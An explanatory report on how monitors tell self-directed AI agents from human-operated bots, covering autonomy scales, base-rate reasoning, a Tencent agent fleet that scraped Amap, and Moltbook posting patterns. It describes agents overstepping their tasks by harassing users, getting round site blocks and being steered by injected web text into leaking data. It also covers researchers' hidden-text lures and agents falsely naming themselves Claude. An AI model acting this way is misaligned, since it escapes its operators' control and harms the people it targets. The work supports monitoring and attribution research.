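# Telling autonomous AI agents apart from human-operated bots in monitoring data

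## What it means for an agent to act without a human operator

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, chooses a series of steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The operator is the person or organisation that launched the agent and can direct or stop it. A human-operated bot is an automated account or program whose actions a person scripts, prompts or approves. Agents and bots often leave similar traces in monitoring data (the posts, page requests, logins and payments that platforms, security teams and researchers collect).

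Some researchers already study agents with the methods of disease surveillance. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, applied an infection model to the way talk of particular capabilities spread across a social network for agents. But cases are harder to confirm for agents than for a bacterial disease. A laboratory can grow the bacterium from a patient's sample, whereas an account that looks like an agent's may be run by a person. Anyone with a chatbot can open an account, give it a machine's name and post in a machine's voice, and a ten-line script can keep the account busy overnight. Agents can also be mistaken for people. An agent can change its tone, switch languages and adapt mid-conversation, and Tang and Saadé (2026) point out in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that this makes its activity hard to distinguish from a person's.

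The field has no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, contrasts the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic requires that the language model direct its own process and its own use of tools. Read generously, OpenAI's definition could include a script that sends out invoices every Friday, but Anthropic's excludes it.

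### Five questions in place of one

"Is it autonomous?" runs together several things that can vary separately. Five narrower questions pull them apart:

1. Is software acting, or a person?
2. Does a language model choose the steps?
3. Does a person steer or approve anything during the run?
4. Did the operator permit the action?
5. Can an operator still stop it?

The question outsiders have the best chance of answering is whether software is acting. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) used a website with hidden instruments to record visits from six AI web agents, human users and traditional crawlers (programs that fetch pages in bulk). It compared the timing of requests, the technical fingerprints of each connection and the way each visitor moved through the pages. Using all these features, its classifier identified every type of visitor correctly. After only three requests, its F1 score, which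 combines the share of true cases found with the share of flags that are right, was above 60%. The test used a controlled site and a fixed list of six agents, so unfamiliar software would presumably be harder to identify. Even a perfect score would establish only that a program is doing the clicking, not who gave it its orders.

Whether a language model chooses the steps depends on how the program works internally. Tang and Saadé contrast a scheduled script with an agent that selects its tools and works out intermediate steps. Older automation, such as trading bots and ad-buying platforms, pursued a fixed objective through a bounded set of actions, so an observer could mostly list in advance what it might do. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade systems by how much of the program's flow the model controls. At the lowest level,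 the program merely prints the model's output. At higher levels, the model picks between two branches, then selects a tool and its inputs, then decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. A monitor almost always sees only the results of this flow, and an account that posts three times a day could be running a program at any level. A sensible response to an obstacle that no script's author would have foreseen suggests that a model is choosing the steps, but a person at a keyboard could respond the same way.

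Whether a person steers during the run is the hardest of the five questions to answer from outside. Self-directed execution means that a language model chooses the steps of a run and no person steers it meanwhile. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that nobody can recognise it in a single post. The operator could have told the agent privately, beforehand, to write about that topic, in the style of that community, at around that hour. The text, timing, votes and replies would be the same as if the agent had composed the post without direction, so an observer who cannot see the instructions cannot tell which happened. Zerhoudi and colleagues treat direction as a continuum, from "be helpful" to dictating the exact text and hour, and reason that if its two ends look alike, no finer grading is possible.

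One conjecture is that a single post generally can't show whether a person instructed the agent to write it. An exception is when an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than any person could write and send an instruction, in which case it probably acted without one. A slow response doesn't show whether a person was involved. Even when no single post can be classified, groups of agents may still differ measurably.

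A hidden instruction could explain any post, but that doesn't mean it explains every post equally well. If operators seldom dictate the tone and timing of routine comments, a routine comment is still slight evidence that the agent acted without direction. Outsiders don't know how often operators give such instructions, so they can't say how strong that evidence is.

Even the company that runs an AI model can only partly see whether a human is involved in an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) made by customers' agents. Anthropic's own model, Claude, judged the context of each call, and about 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported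 a human where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. Some human involvement may also go uncounted, because customers can review an agent's work in systems that Anthropic cannot see. The data cover only Anthropic's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026.

The same research shows that people can supervise an agent without approving each of its actions. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that autonomy is a property of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product together, rather than a fixed property of the model.

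Whether an agent acts without human control is a separate question from whether its operator permitted the action. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm that a benign operator never sought from harm that a malicious operator launched the agent to cause. In one of its examples, a customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates into harassment. In another, an agent conducts romance scams with hundreds of victims. Neither needs a person controlling it. The retention agent is a rogue agent because it has taken an unauthorised action, one its operator did not permit or intend, whereas the scam agent is doing what its operator launched it to do. Recipients see unpleasant messages in both cases. An agent may also read a malicious instruction planted on a web page and start sending out private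 data, in which case whoever planted the instruction is steering it, rather than its operator.

An ownerless agent is one that keeps running although no operator can direct or stop it. Operator loss is the moment when an operator stops directing the agent, paying for it or having access to it. Whether an operator can still stop an agent depends on who controls its accounts, machines and money, which its behaviour may not reveal. An ownerless agent is not necessarily rogue, since it may only be filing harmless weather summaries that someone once requested, and a rogue agent may still have an operator who can easily stop it.

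Five ordinary cases show how the answers combine.

| Case | Is software acting? | Does a language model choose the steps? | Does a person steer during the run? | Did the operator permit the action? | Can an operator stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled script | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person posting text a model wrote | No, the person posts | No, it supplies only the words | Yes, throughout | Yes, the person is the actor | Yes |
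| Agent on standing instructions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent exceeding its instructions | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No | Usually |
| Ownerless agent | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear; old instructions may still cover it | No |

In four of the five rows no human is operating the system, so an observer who treats the absence of an operator as proof of autonomy will put a decade-old script in the same class as an ownerless agent. The agent on standing instructions differs from the one that exceeds them mainly in the permission column, and from the ownerless agent mainly in the last column. Neither difference may show up in the traffic that a victim or a platform records. Highly autonomous activity can also be routine. In Anthropic's sample, Claude's ratings of automated checks that a system was still running averaged 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk.

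### Published scales of autonomy

Engineers classified automation by level long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment and to the levels of driving automation that now form the basis for regulating self-driving cars. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which classifies agents by the role left to the user.

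The essay follows one request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, through all five levels:

- At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who does the planning and the browsing while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on demand.
- At level 2, *collaborator*, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the work.
- At level 3, *consultant*, the agent plans and works alone for long stretches but asks for opinions and preferences.
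- At level 4, *approver*, it contacts the user only when it cannot proceed, for instance because it needs a password or a signature on a consequential step.
- At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

"Operator" here means a user involved in every decision, which is narrower than the person or organisation behind an agent. An observer at level 5 is also an operator in the wider sense, as long as the off-switch works. The scale has no level for an agent that nobody can switch off, which is reasonable in a guide to designing products, but this is the case that most worries people who monitor agents.

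The scale is hard to apply to monitoring data for two other reasons. First, the essay defines autonomy as the extent to which developers *designed* an agent to run without its user, and treats this as a choice separate from capability: a very capable agent can be built to ask before each action, and a calculator can run unattended for months. Monitoring data records an agent's behaviour but not its design. The essay's proposed test for measuring the level is to run an agent on tasks without help, then add human involvement in stages until it passes, which requires the cooperation of whoever holds the agent. Second, the "user" may itself be another AI agent, so a level 1 agent that obeys every command may be taking its commands from software rather than a person.

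Lassiter and Bent compare the Knight Institute levels with three other scales, including one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD scale separates systems that wait for a person's approval ("human-in-the-loop"), those that act unless a person intervenes ("human-on-the-loop") and those that act with no human involvement ("human-out-of-the-loop"). The middle grade is useful because it distinguishes directing a system from being able to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues' ladder deals with whether a model chooses the steps. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for an agent, from "hands on", where the agent acts only when a person invokes it, to "mind off", where the organisation delegates authority itself within set policies. It predicts that most real applications will sit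 in the lower three of the five grades. An agent that exceeds its instructions is by definition operating outside its grade, which only someone who knows the grade can recognise.

### What one sign is worth

Since outsiders can rarely observe the answers directly, they have to infer them from signs, such as an account that posts at every hour of the day. Medicine has a settled vocabulary for how far a sign should move an opinion. The *base rate* is the share of all examined cases that truly are of the kind sought. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a test flags, and *specificity* the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. *The test characteristics of a biased or ignorant diagnostician* writes them as conditional probabilities: the chance of a positive result given the condition, and the chance of a negative result given its absence. The *likelihood ratio* combines them and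 measures how many times more probable a sign is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

To use it, one has to express the base rate as odds, as *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* explains, and multiply. With several signs the multiplication goes on, one ratio after another:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

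Suppose one in every thousand accounts on a platform is a self-directed agent, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. Suppose also that 80% of these agents post around the clock, compared with 4% of other accounts, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. An account that posts around the clock then has odds of 20 to 999 of being a self-directed agent, or a probability of about 2%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the odds to 400 to 999, or a probability of about 29%, so the account is still more likely not to be a self-directed agent.

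Counting a million accounts through the same steps shows why. The bottom row shows the case where the second sign is correlated with the first.

| Accounts remaining | Self-directed agents | Other accounts | Share that are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts examined | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Those with the first sign | 800 | 39,960 | 2.0% |
| Those with a second, independent sign too | 640 | 1,598 | 28.6% |
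| Those with a second, correlated sign too | 720 | 15,984 | 4.3% |

Non-agents are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than real detections. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this point about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and argued that the rate of false alarms is what limits such a system. The same is true of the invented platform. If the first sign caught every agent instead of 80% of them, the share of flagged cases that are agents would rise only from 2% to 2.4%. If false alarms fell from 4% to 0.4%, that share would rise to about 17%.

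Correlated signs add less because they partly repeat each other. Suppose the second sign is even spacing between posts. A person who uses a scheduling tool will post both around the clock and at even intervals because of the tool. The bottom row of the table assumes that 40% of the non-agents who showed the first sign also show the second, compared with 90% of the agents, so the second ratio is 2.25 instead of 20. If the signs always appear together, the second adds nothing. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in patients. When tests depend on each other, the sensitivity and specificity of one vary with the result of the other. Repeated testing can overcome a low base rate only while the tests stay independent given the patient's true state, according to *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*. *A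 review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls positive correlation the more plausible assumption and, where nobody has measured it, recommends trying a range of values. That seems right for monitoring too, where timing, wording and account details often come from the same software.

The ratios are also uncertain. The same review describes a screening test that caught 9 of 10 bowel cancers. Its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but with so few cases the confidence interval runs from 55.5% to 99.7%. A monitor with only a handful of confirmed self-directed agents has the same problem. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, notes that the ratios, unlike the share of flags that are correct, do not change with the base rate. In principle, then, a ratio measured on one platform should apply to another. In practice, it also depends on who the non-agents are, and an impostor who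 learns which signs a monitor relies on can produce them.

Each of the five questions has its own base rate and likelihood ratios. On a network that admits only agents, the base rate for "software is acting" should be close to 100%, while the base rate for "nobody is steering" may be unknown. Evenly spaced posts may be twenty times more common among programs than among people and still be useless for telling a self-directed agent from a script, because both post at regular intervals.

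### Who needs the answer, and for what

Someone responding to an intrusion or a flood of posts can often act without knowing much about its source. Tang and Saadé observe that responders can isolate systems, patch the weakness and revoke access before anyone knows the source. In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, contained an intrusion before anyone had connected it to agents that OpenAI was testing. It does help responders to know whether someone can switch the agent off. If an agent runs on a vendor's model, the vendor can throttle or suspend the account.

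The investigator has the most demanding task, because legal and diplomatic action depends on attribution, which means finding out who or what carried out an action and for whom. What the operator permitted matters as much as how the action was carried out, since a company whose agent misread a goal and a gang whose agent did as it was told call for different treatment. People and agents may also share the work. Chocron and colleagues explain that the evidence is hard to assemble because the victim holds the traffic and the visible actions, the vendor holds the account and the model's logs, and neither set identifies the operator without the other. Attribution can also affect insurance coverage. Tang and Saadé note that insurers usually decide coverage by whether an act was malicious, but uncertainty about who or what carried it out can affect whether an exclusion for acts of war applies.

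Someone tracking a trend can tolerate errors about individual accounts if the error rates are known and stable. On the invented platform, one sign flags 40,760 accounts, of which 800 are self-directed agents. If scheduling tools became twice as popular among ordinary users and false alarms doubled as a result, the number of flags would nearly double without any new agents. The analyst therefore needs to check a sample of flagged accounts against something more reliable than the sign, such as the operators' own records, and repeat the check as users' habits change.

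## What agents say about themselves

The easiest evidence for a monitor to collect is what an account says about itself. Agents often identify themselves before anyone asks, as some did when they signed themselves as OpenAI's on a German wiki. Usually nobody can check these claims. In October 2026, however, researchers questioned agents that were still running, and the company operating them made its own statement two days after the full findings came out, so the agents' answers can be partly checked.

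### Agents that looked up zoo entrances

Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, agents on Tencent Cloud, the server-rental business of the Chinese company Tencent, made more than 2,600 attempts to get information from Amap, the navigation app of Tencent's rival Alibaba, according to a group of independent researchers called the Swarmchasers. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* puts the number at 2,818. The agents were using a service that inspects suspicious links, and the researchers tracked them through its public reports.

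The agents worked on oddly minor questions, typically ones like which entrance of Chengdu Zoo most Amap users head for. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports one result, in which 71% went to the north gate, 23% to the east gate and 6% to the south-east gate. In other runs, agents looked for the same information about parks, museums and hospitals. TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* reports that the agents also worked on a dashboard of cancer statistics for British Columbia on 30 September, and that most attempts failed.

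Each run dealt with one place, and on the busiest day four to eight runs were usually active at once. The Swarmchasers found no sign that the runs communicated, so they called them a fleet rather than a swarm. By 4 October the fleet had asked much the same question about 216 places, which looks more like a test than like questions from 216 customers. The Swarmchasers' preliminary report, published that day, already suggested an evaluation as one explanation.

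### Getting the agents to write back

After publishing, the researchers noticed the word "fleet" appearing in the agents' own output. They took this as a sign that the agents had read the report, and added a message to its web page that browsers don't display but programs reading the page's code can find. The message advertised a service to help agents fetch data and gave an inbox address. It was partly untrue. According to TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!*, the text suggested that the service had already helped other agents and could connect them with an assistant able to control a computer. The researchers ran the inbox themselves, with a Claude agent helping to write the answers.

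Messages began arriving on 7 October. Rowan Howard-Jones, the researcher who set up the inbox, found about ten the day after she opened it. The page asked visitors to name their model, task and operator. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* quotes one answer: "Model: Claude (Anthropic), running in Claude Code". Xataka's *Han pillado a una flota de agentes de IA rebeldes* describes vaguer replies, including one from "an automated research agent" that was checking a public map figure and others that denied belonging to any fleet. Several agents declined to give technical details, citing security.

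The researchers then invited Dylan Freedman, a reporter at The New York Times, to send the agents his own question. He addressed them as a fleet and asked who they were and what motivated them. About an hour later, a reply came back in Chinese. Its writer claimed to be a single assistant, Anthropic's Claude running in Claude Code, that was answering a user's factual question about a tourist site and was not part of any coordinated action. Freedman's account appears in Spanish as Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026).

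The denial of coordination in that reply agrees with the public reports, and a run working alone would have no view of the others anyway. The mention of a "user" is more doubtful, since Tencent later said it had been evaluating models. A model receives a test question as the same kind of text as a customer's question, so the reply could be wrong about the user without being made up. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* reports that the agents said their motive was to answer users' questions as accurately as possible. Almost any assistant would say that, whoever built it, so the statement doesn't help identify one.

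When the agents named the services they had tried, their answers matched what the researchers had observed. A plausible reason is that the text a model works from normally includes a record of its steps so far, but need not include the model's correct name. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the agents appear to have read a report that described their own activity. One agent wrote that Amap had blocked its Tencent sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs), which would have been a good clue to the operator if the preliminary report had not already discussed Tencent Cloud.

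### Comparing the name with the code

The name "Claude" appeared in the data before anyone asked a question. By 4 October, 211 of the link-checking reports carried the label "claude". That is about 12% of reports if, as Infobae says, the 211 were among the 1,810 from the peak day, or about 10% if, as Tom's Hardware says, they were among the 2,048 since 28 September.

To test whether the label was right, the Swarmchasers had 12 models write programs under restrictions similar to the fleet's and compared the results with 426 programs recovered from the fleet. One measure was whether the opening line of a web page, which declares its format, was in capital or small letters. Both work equally well, so the choice is a matter of habit. Exame's *Eu sou o Claude* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test.

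| Sign | In the fleet | In tests of Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Label "claude" on the work | 211 of 2,048 reports | Never |
| Capital letters in the opening declaration | 0 of 426 programs | 79% to 97% of programs |
| Whole program on a single line | About two thirds of programs | 3% to 10% of programs |

A tag containing Claude's name is evidence against the agent being Claude. The Claude models that the researchers tested never put their own name in a tag, though the researchers cautioned that these tests were small.

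The 426 programs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all came from one operation and probably from one set of instructions. An instruction to keep code compact, for example, could have influenced every program in the same way. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on how closely the researchers' restrictions matched the real ones, which Tencent has not published.

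Even if the fleet used a mixture of models, Claude's share of the programs was probably close to zero, unless the fleet's instructions completely suppressed its habit of using capital letters. If Claude had written only a tenth of the programs, roughly the share of reports with the label, more than 30 of the 426 would have had capital letters at the rates in the tests, but none did.

Identifying the model that wrote the code is harder than ruling one out. In the preliminary comparison, the fleet's code resembled code from Tencent's Hunyuan models and from GLM, a model made by the Chinese company Zhipu, more than it resembled code from Claude. One classifier gave Claude a 0% reading, and a second also ranked Tencent's Hy4 first. The preliminary report therefore called it almost certain that the fleet was not Claude. The full report of 14 October was more cautious and left open which model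 or models the fleet used. That seems right, because a classifier ranks some candidate first even when the correct model is not on its list, and 12 models are a small share of those a company might test.

Style is more useful for linking pieces of activity than for identifying the model behind them. After Reuters reported on the wiki agents, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a member of the Swarmchasers, gave the published data to his own agent and had it search for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by September. This kind of search doesn't require identifying the model correctly, as long as the agents' habits persist from site to site.

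### Why a model gives the wrong name

An agent may give a particular name because its instructions told it to. The software that runs an agent sends the model a system prompt, a block of instructions that often includes a name, before the user's request. In *抓包逆向分析智能体运行时*, a programmer writing as coolbeevip intercepted the traffic from Claude Code, a command-line program (CLI), and found a fixed sentence in it: "You are Claude Code, Anthropic’s official CLI for Claude." The sentence was present even when the model only had to write a short title for the session. The model, the software around it and the server can come from three different suppliers, so another company's model will receive the same sentence if someone runs it with the same instructions. The Swarmchasers think Tencent's agents were most likely working from a copy of Claude Code's instructions.

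The name can also come from training. A model trained on another model's output, a process known as distillation, can pick up how that model introduces itself. Caixin Global (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused companies including DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using Claude to generate more than 16 million outputs for training. The accusation was against other firms and is not evidence about Tencent. Training on conversations with Claude that people have posted online could have a similar effect without deliberate distillation.

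The Swarmchasers asked several models, with no system prompt, what they were and which company had trained them. Tencent's Hy3 said it was Claude in 29 of 36 trials, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 9 of 44. In a further 12 trials of each in Chinese, neither model named Claude.

That last result is relevant to Freedman's exchange, because the reply was in Chinese and named the product, Claude Code, as well as the model. Copied instructions would explain the product name, but a habit picked up in training would not obviously do so. However, there were only 12 Chinese trials, and finding no cases in 12 is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in four. The fleet may also have run on neither model. Exame notes that the researchers confirmed neither explanation and found no intent to deceive, which neither explanation requires.

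The trials can also be used to estimate how strongly the answer "I am Claude" indicates that an account is run by Claude. Suppose a monitor has narrowed an account down to Claude or Hy3, considers them equally likely, and assumes that Claude always names itself correctly. Hy3 gives the same answer about 81% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.2, and the probability that the account is Claude rises only from 50% to 55%. If the alternative is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gave the answer 20% of the time, the ratio is about 4.9 and the probability rises to 83%. If both candidates run under instructions that name Claude, the ratio is close to 1 and the answer provides almost no evidence.

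These figures come from small samples (for Hy3, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 90%) and from one way of asking. Changing only the language completely changed the result. A monitor would therefore have to measure the rate for each model, language and set of instructions, but outsiders normally can't see the instructions.

### What Tencent's statement settled

Before Tencent commented, the evidence for its involvement came from servers. All 17 of the agents' data inboxes that the researchers inspected had been set up from Tencent Cloud machines in Hong Kong. Requests from the agents' machines also passed through a proxy, an intermediary server, named "hysandbox-ats", whose first two letters match Tencent's abbreviation for Hunyuan. But anyone can rent Tencent's servers, and the proxy's name is self-reported, since whoever runs a proxy chooses its name. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam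 driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) also points out this limit.

On 16 October Tencent's Hunyuan unit posted on X that agents it used to evaluate third-party models had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior". It said the activity did not come from Hunyuan models and that an internal review had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. Tencent promised tighter network controls and closer monitoring. The statement confirmed the researchers' main inference that Tencent was the operator, and matched what an unnamed source close to the company had already told them.

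The model remains unidentified. Tencent did not name the third-party models, and it has an obvious interest in denying that its own products were involved. Its denial also rules out the model family that best matched the code. Perhaps the classifiers were wrong, or a third-party model with a similar style wrote the code. GLM is one possibility, since it is not Tencent's and its style was also close. Claude is also a third-party model, and only the comparison of code and labels counts against it.

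Tencent's word "unintended" is its own judgement about whether the operator permitted the behaviour. Howard-Jones's rough test for a rogue agent is whether it acts outside the bounds of its task. In the example she gave Mint, someone asks an agent for a bank balance but forgets to supply the login details, and the agent should not hack into the bank to get it. The fleet counts as rogue by that test. TechRadar objects that if a test asks for figures only Amap displays, and the agents have no legitimate way to reach them, misbehaving is almost the only way to answer correctly. Responsibility then lies largely with whoever set the question.

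It is also unclear whether anyone intervened. The fleet remained active after the preliminary report, and its last recorded activity was four days later, on 8 October. The source close to Tencent described the project as temporary and finished, which could mean that the test ran to its end or that somebody stopped it.

### What a reply can establish

A message in the researchers' inbox showed that something had read the hidden text and acted on it. Monperrus (2026), in *Prompt Injection Experiment*, separated this kind of evidence from a visitor's account of its own identity in a test on a personal website in April. The pages carried tiny white text telling visiting agents to request a certain address and include their own name and a code for the version of the text they had read. A request with only the code counted as partial confirmation, and full confirmation required the name too. Even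 full confirmation establishes only that the visitor supplied a name, which may be wrong for the same reasons that Hy3's was.

A person could have sent either kind of message. Anyone can open a page's source code, find the text that the browser does not display, and type "I am Claude" into the inbox it advertises. One stranger left a note in an inbox that this fleet's agents were using, citing the preliminary report and advising the operator to change its infrastructure. Another Amap-related inbox came from Iraq, and the researchers attributed it to a person rather than the fleet. Freedman's reply took about an hour, which is long enough for a person to have written it.

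Information that outsiders do not yet have is better evidence of who wrote a message. The researchers recorded one request that reached a data inbox one second after the inbox was created and 35 seconds before its address became public. At that point, only the environment that had created the inbox could have had the address. The messages about zoos and car parks are weaker evidence, because the preliminary report had already described the fleet's tasks. The most specific of them confirmed that six location labels matched results the agent had obtained separately. A prankster could have written that, but it seems unlikely.

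The roughly ten early messages do not represent the whole fleet, which had covered 216 places, one per run, by 4 October. They came only from agents that found the page, accepted the offer of help and managed to write. If the fleet mixed several models, the replies would include none from a model that ignored hidden text.

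## Timing and writing patterns on a social network for agents

What an agent says about itself depends on its instructions and training, so monitors also study how it behaves. Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, gave researchers a large supply of agent behaviour to study. The site resembles Reddit, with topic pages, posts, comments and votes, but only AI agents may post. *Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, reports that within days it grew from 149 agents to 27,269, which wrote 137,000 posts.

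Agents on Moltbook appeared to found a religion, declare humanity obsolete and invent a private language. How much this reveals about agents depends on whether people were directing them. Owners can tell their agents what to post, and for a time leaked credentials let outsiders post in any agent's name. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) nevertheless treats Moltbook as a society with "no human users in the interaction loop". Nearly everything on the site is posted through software, so the open question is whether a person directs it.

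### The heartbeat

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. A timer called the "heartbeat" wakes the agent at intervals. Each time, OpenClaw gives the model a prompt and a checklist, and the agent reads the site, decides whether to post, comment or vote, and goes dormant again. Moltbook's instruction file sets a minimum of four hours between visits. Owners can configure the interval. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the site's nominal limit as one post every 30 minutes. A separate mechanism wakes an agent immediately when another account mentions it.

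Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that the timer should leave a trace. An agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who tells it to post now would break the rhythm. The measure Li used is the coefficient of variation, which compares the spread of the gaps between posts with their average length:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

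Dividing by the mean puts an account that posts hourly on the same scale as one that posts daily. Li called an account autonomous if its coefficient was below 0.5, human-influenced if it was above 1.0, and unclear if it was in between. Here is the calculation for two invented accounts that each posted six times in 20 hours.

| Step | Regular account | Irregular account |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between posts, in hours | 4, 5, 4, 3, 4 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 14, 4 |
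| Mean gap | 4 | 4 |
| Squared distances from the mean | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 12.25, 9, 12.25, 100, 0 |
| Average of the squares | 0.4 | 26.7 |
| Standard deviation (its square root) | 0.63 | 5.17 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.16 | 1.29 |
| Li's label | Autonomous | Human-influenced |

The irregular account might belong to someone who prompts an agent a few times in an evening and returns the next day. The upper cut-off also has a natural meaning, because the gaps between random events with a steady average rate have a coefficient of variation of about 1. However, Li took the cut-offs from general statistical convention and did not calibrate them on accounts whose owners' behaviour was documented.

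### How many accounts the method could label

Li published a version dated 7 February and then a revision with more data and a stricter minimum number of posts.

| | Version of 7 February | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 10 days | 14 days |
| Accounts that had posted | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Minimum posts for a label | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts with a label | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
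| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The percentages cover only the labelled accounts. Of all 55,932 accounts in the revision, about 2.7% count as autonomous and 9.6% as human-influenced, while 82% had posted too little to be labelled. Li acknowledges that these quiet accounts may well differ from the busy ones.

Accounts with few posts can also look regular by chance. If a person posts at random moments, three posts give only two gaps, and the chance that these are similar enough for a coefficient below 0.5 is 35% or 50%, depending on which of two common formulas for the standard deviation the analyst uses. With five posts, the chance is 13% or 20%. It keeps falling as posts accumulate, so luck probably doesn't explain all of the 15.3%, but it must explain some of it.

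The labels are also unstable over time. Of 629 accounts that Li classed as autonomous in the first period, 474 posted nothing in the following days. Extending the observation from ten to fourteen days lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, because some accounts that had looked regular no longer did.

### Six viral stories

Li traced six stories that had spread beyond the site: claims of consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, manifestos against humans, cryptocurrency promotion, secret languages, and agents' habit of writing about "my human". For each story, Li found the earliest post that matched a keyword search and looked up the timing label of the account that posted it. In the version of 7 February, the earliest matches for consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency came from accounts labelled irregular. The first anti-human post came from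 an account in the unclear band, with a coefficient of 0.88. The accounts that first posted about secret languages and "my human" had posted too little to label.

No story began with a clearly autonomous account. Li presents this as strong evidence that people staged the stories, but it is weaker than that because only four of the six originators had labels. If 15.3% of labelled accounts are autonomous, four accounts drawn at random would include no autonomous one about 51% of the time. With the earlier version's 26.5%, this would happen about 29% of the time.

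The method also judges single posts from data about whole accounts. A coefficient describes everything an account published over days. If the owner prompted the account ten times on Tuesday, its timing becomes irregular, but that is weak evidence about whether the owner prompted the famous post on the previous Thursday. Li's percentages describe a population of accounts, but the verdicts on the six stories concern single posts, which Zerhoudi and colleagues argue nobody can classify from outside.

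The earliest keyword match is not necessarily the origin of a story either. The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought the post too sophisticated for "an untrained system", but a language model is trained and can easily write such a post.

The owner of the agent that founded the religion Crustafarianism said it happened "while I slept", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, although the blog's author suspects that a person helped to keep the religion going. Li labelled the founding account "very irregular". The owner's version of events and Li's label could both be right if the owner gave the agent an idea at bedtime and let it work overnight, or if the owner prompted other posts but not the founding one.

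Li's revision reaches only a mixed conclusion about the secret languages. They reminded many people of a 2017 Facebook experiment in which bots drifted away from English. According to Fortune (2026), that drift came from reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats actions that proved helpful, and Moltbook's posts almost certainly have a different cause.

### The shutdown as a test

Li had no list of accounts that people were known to have prompted. The first version supported the timing labels partly with other signals that seemed to agree with them. Among the most regular accounts, 18.3% had owners with no Twitter/X followers, compared with 28.5% among the most irregular, and Li took such owners as a sign of throwaway identities. In the revised data, the association between timing and both ownership and content fell to a Cramér's V of 0.04, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect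 one, and Li concluded that the main validation had to come from a natural experiment.

Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, after security researchers found the site's database open. When it came back on 3 February, it had cancelled every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected this to affect accounts differently depending on whether a person was steering them.

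The 7 February version reports that human-influenced accounts came back first after the outage. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Its explanation is that people who prompt their agents notice an outage sooner than people who leave their agents alone.

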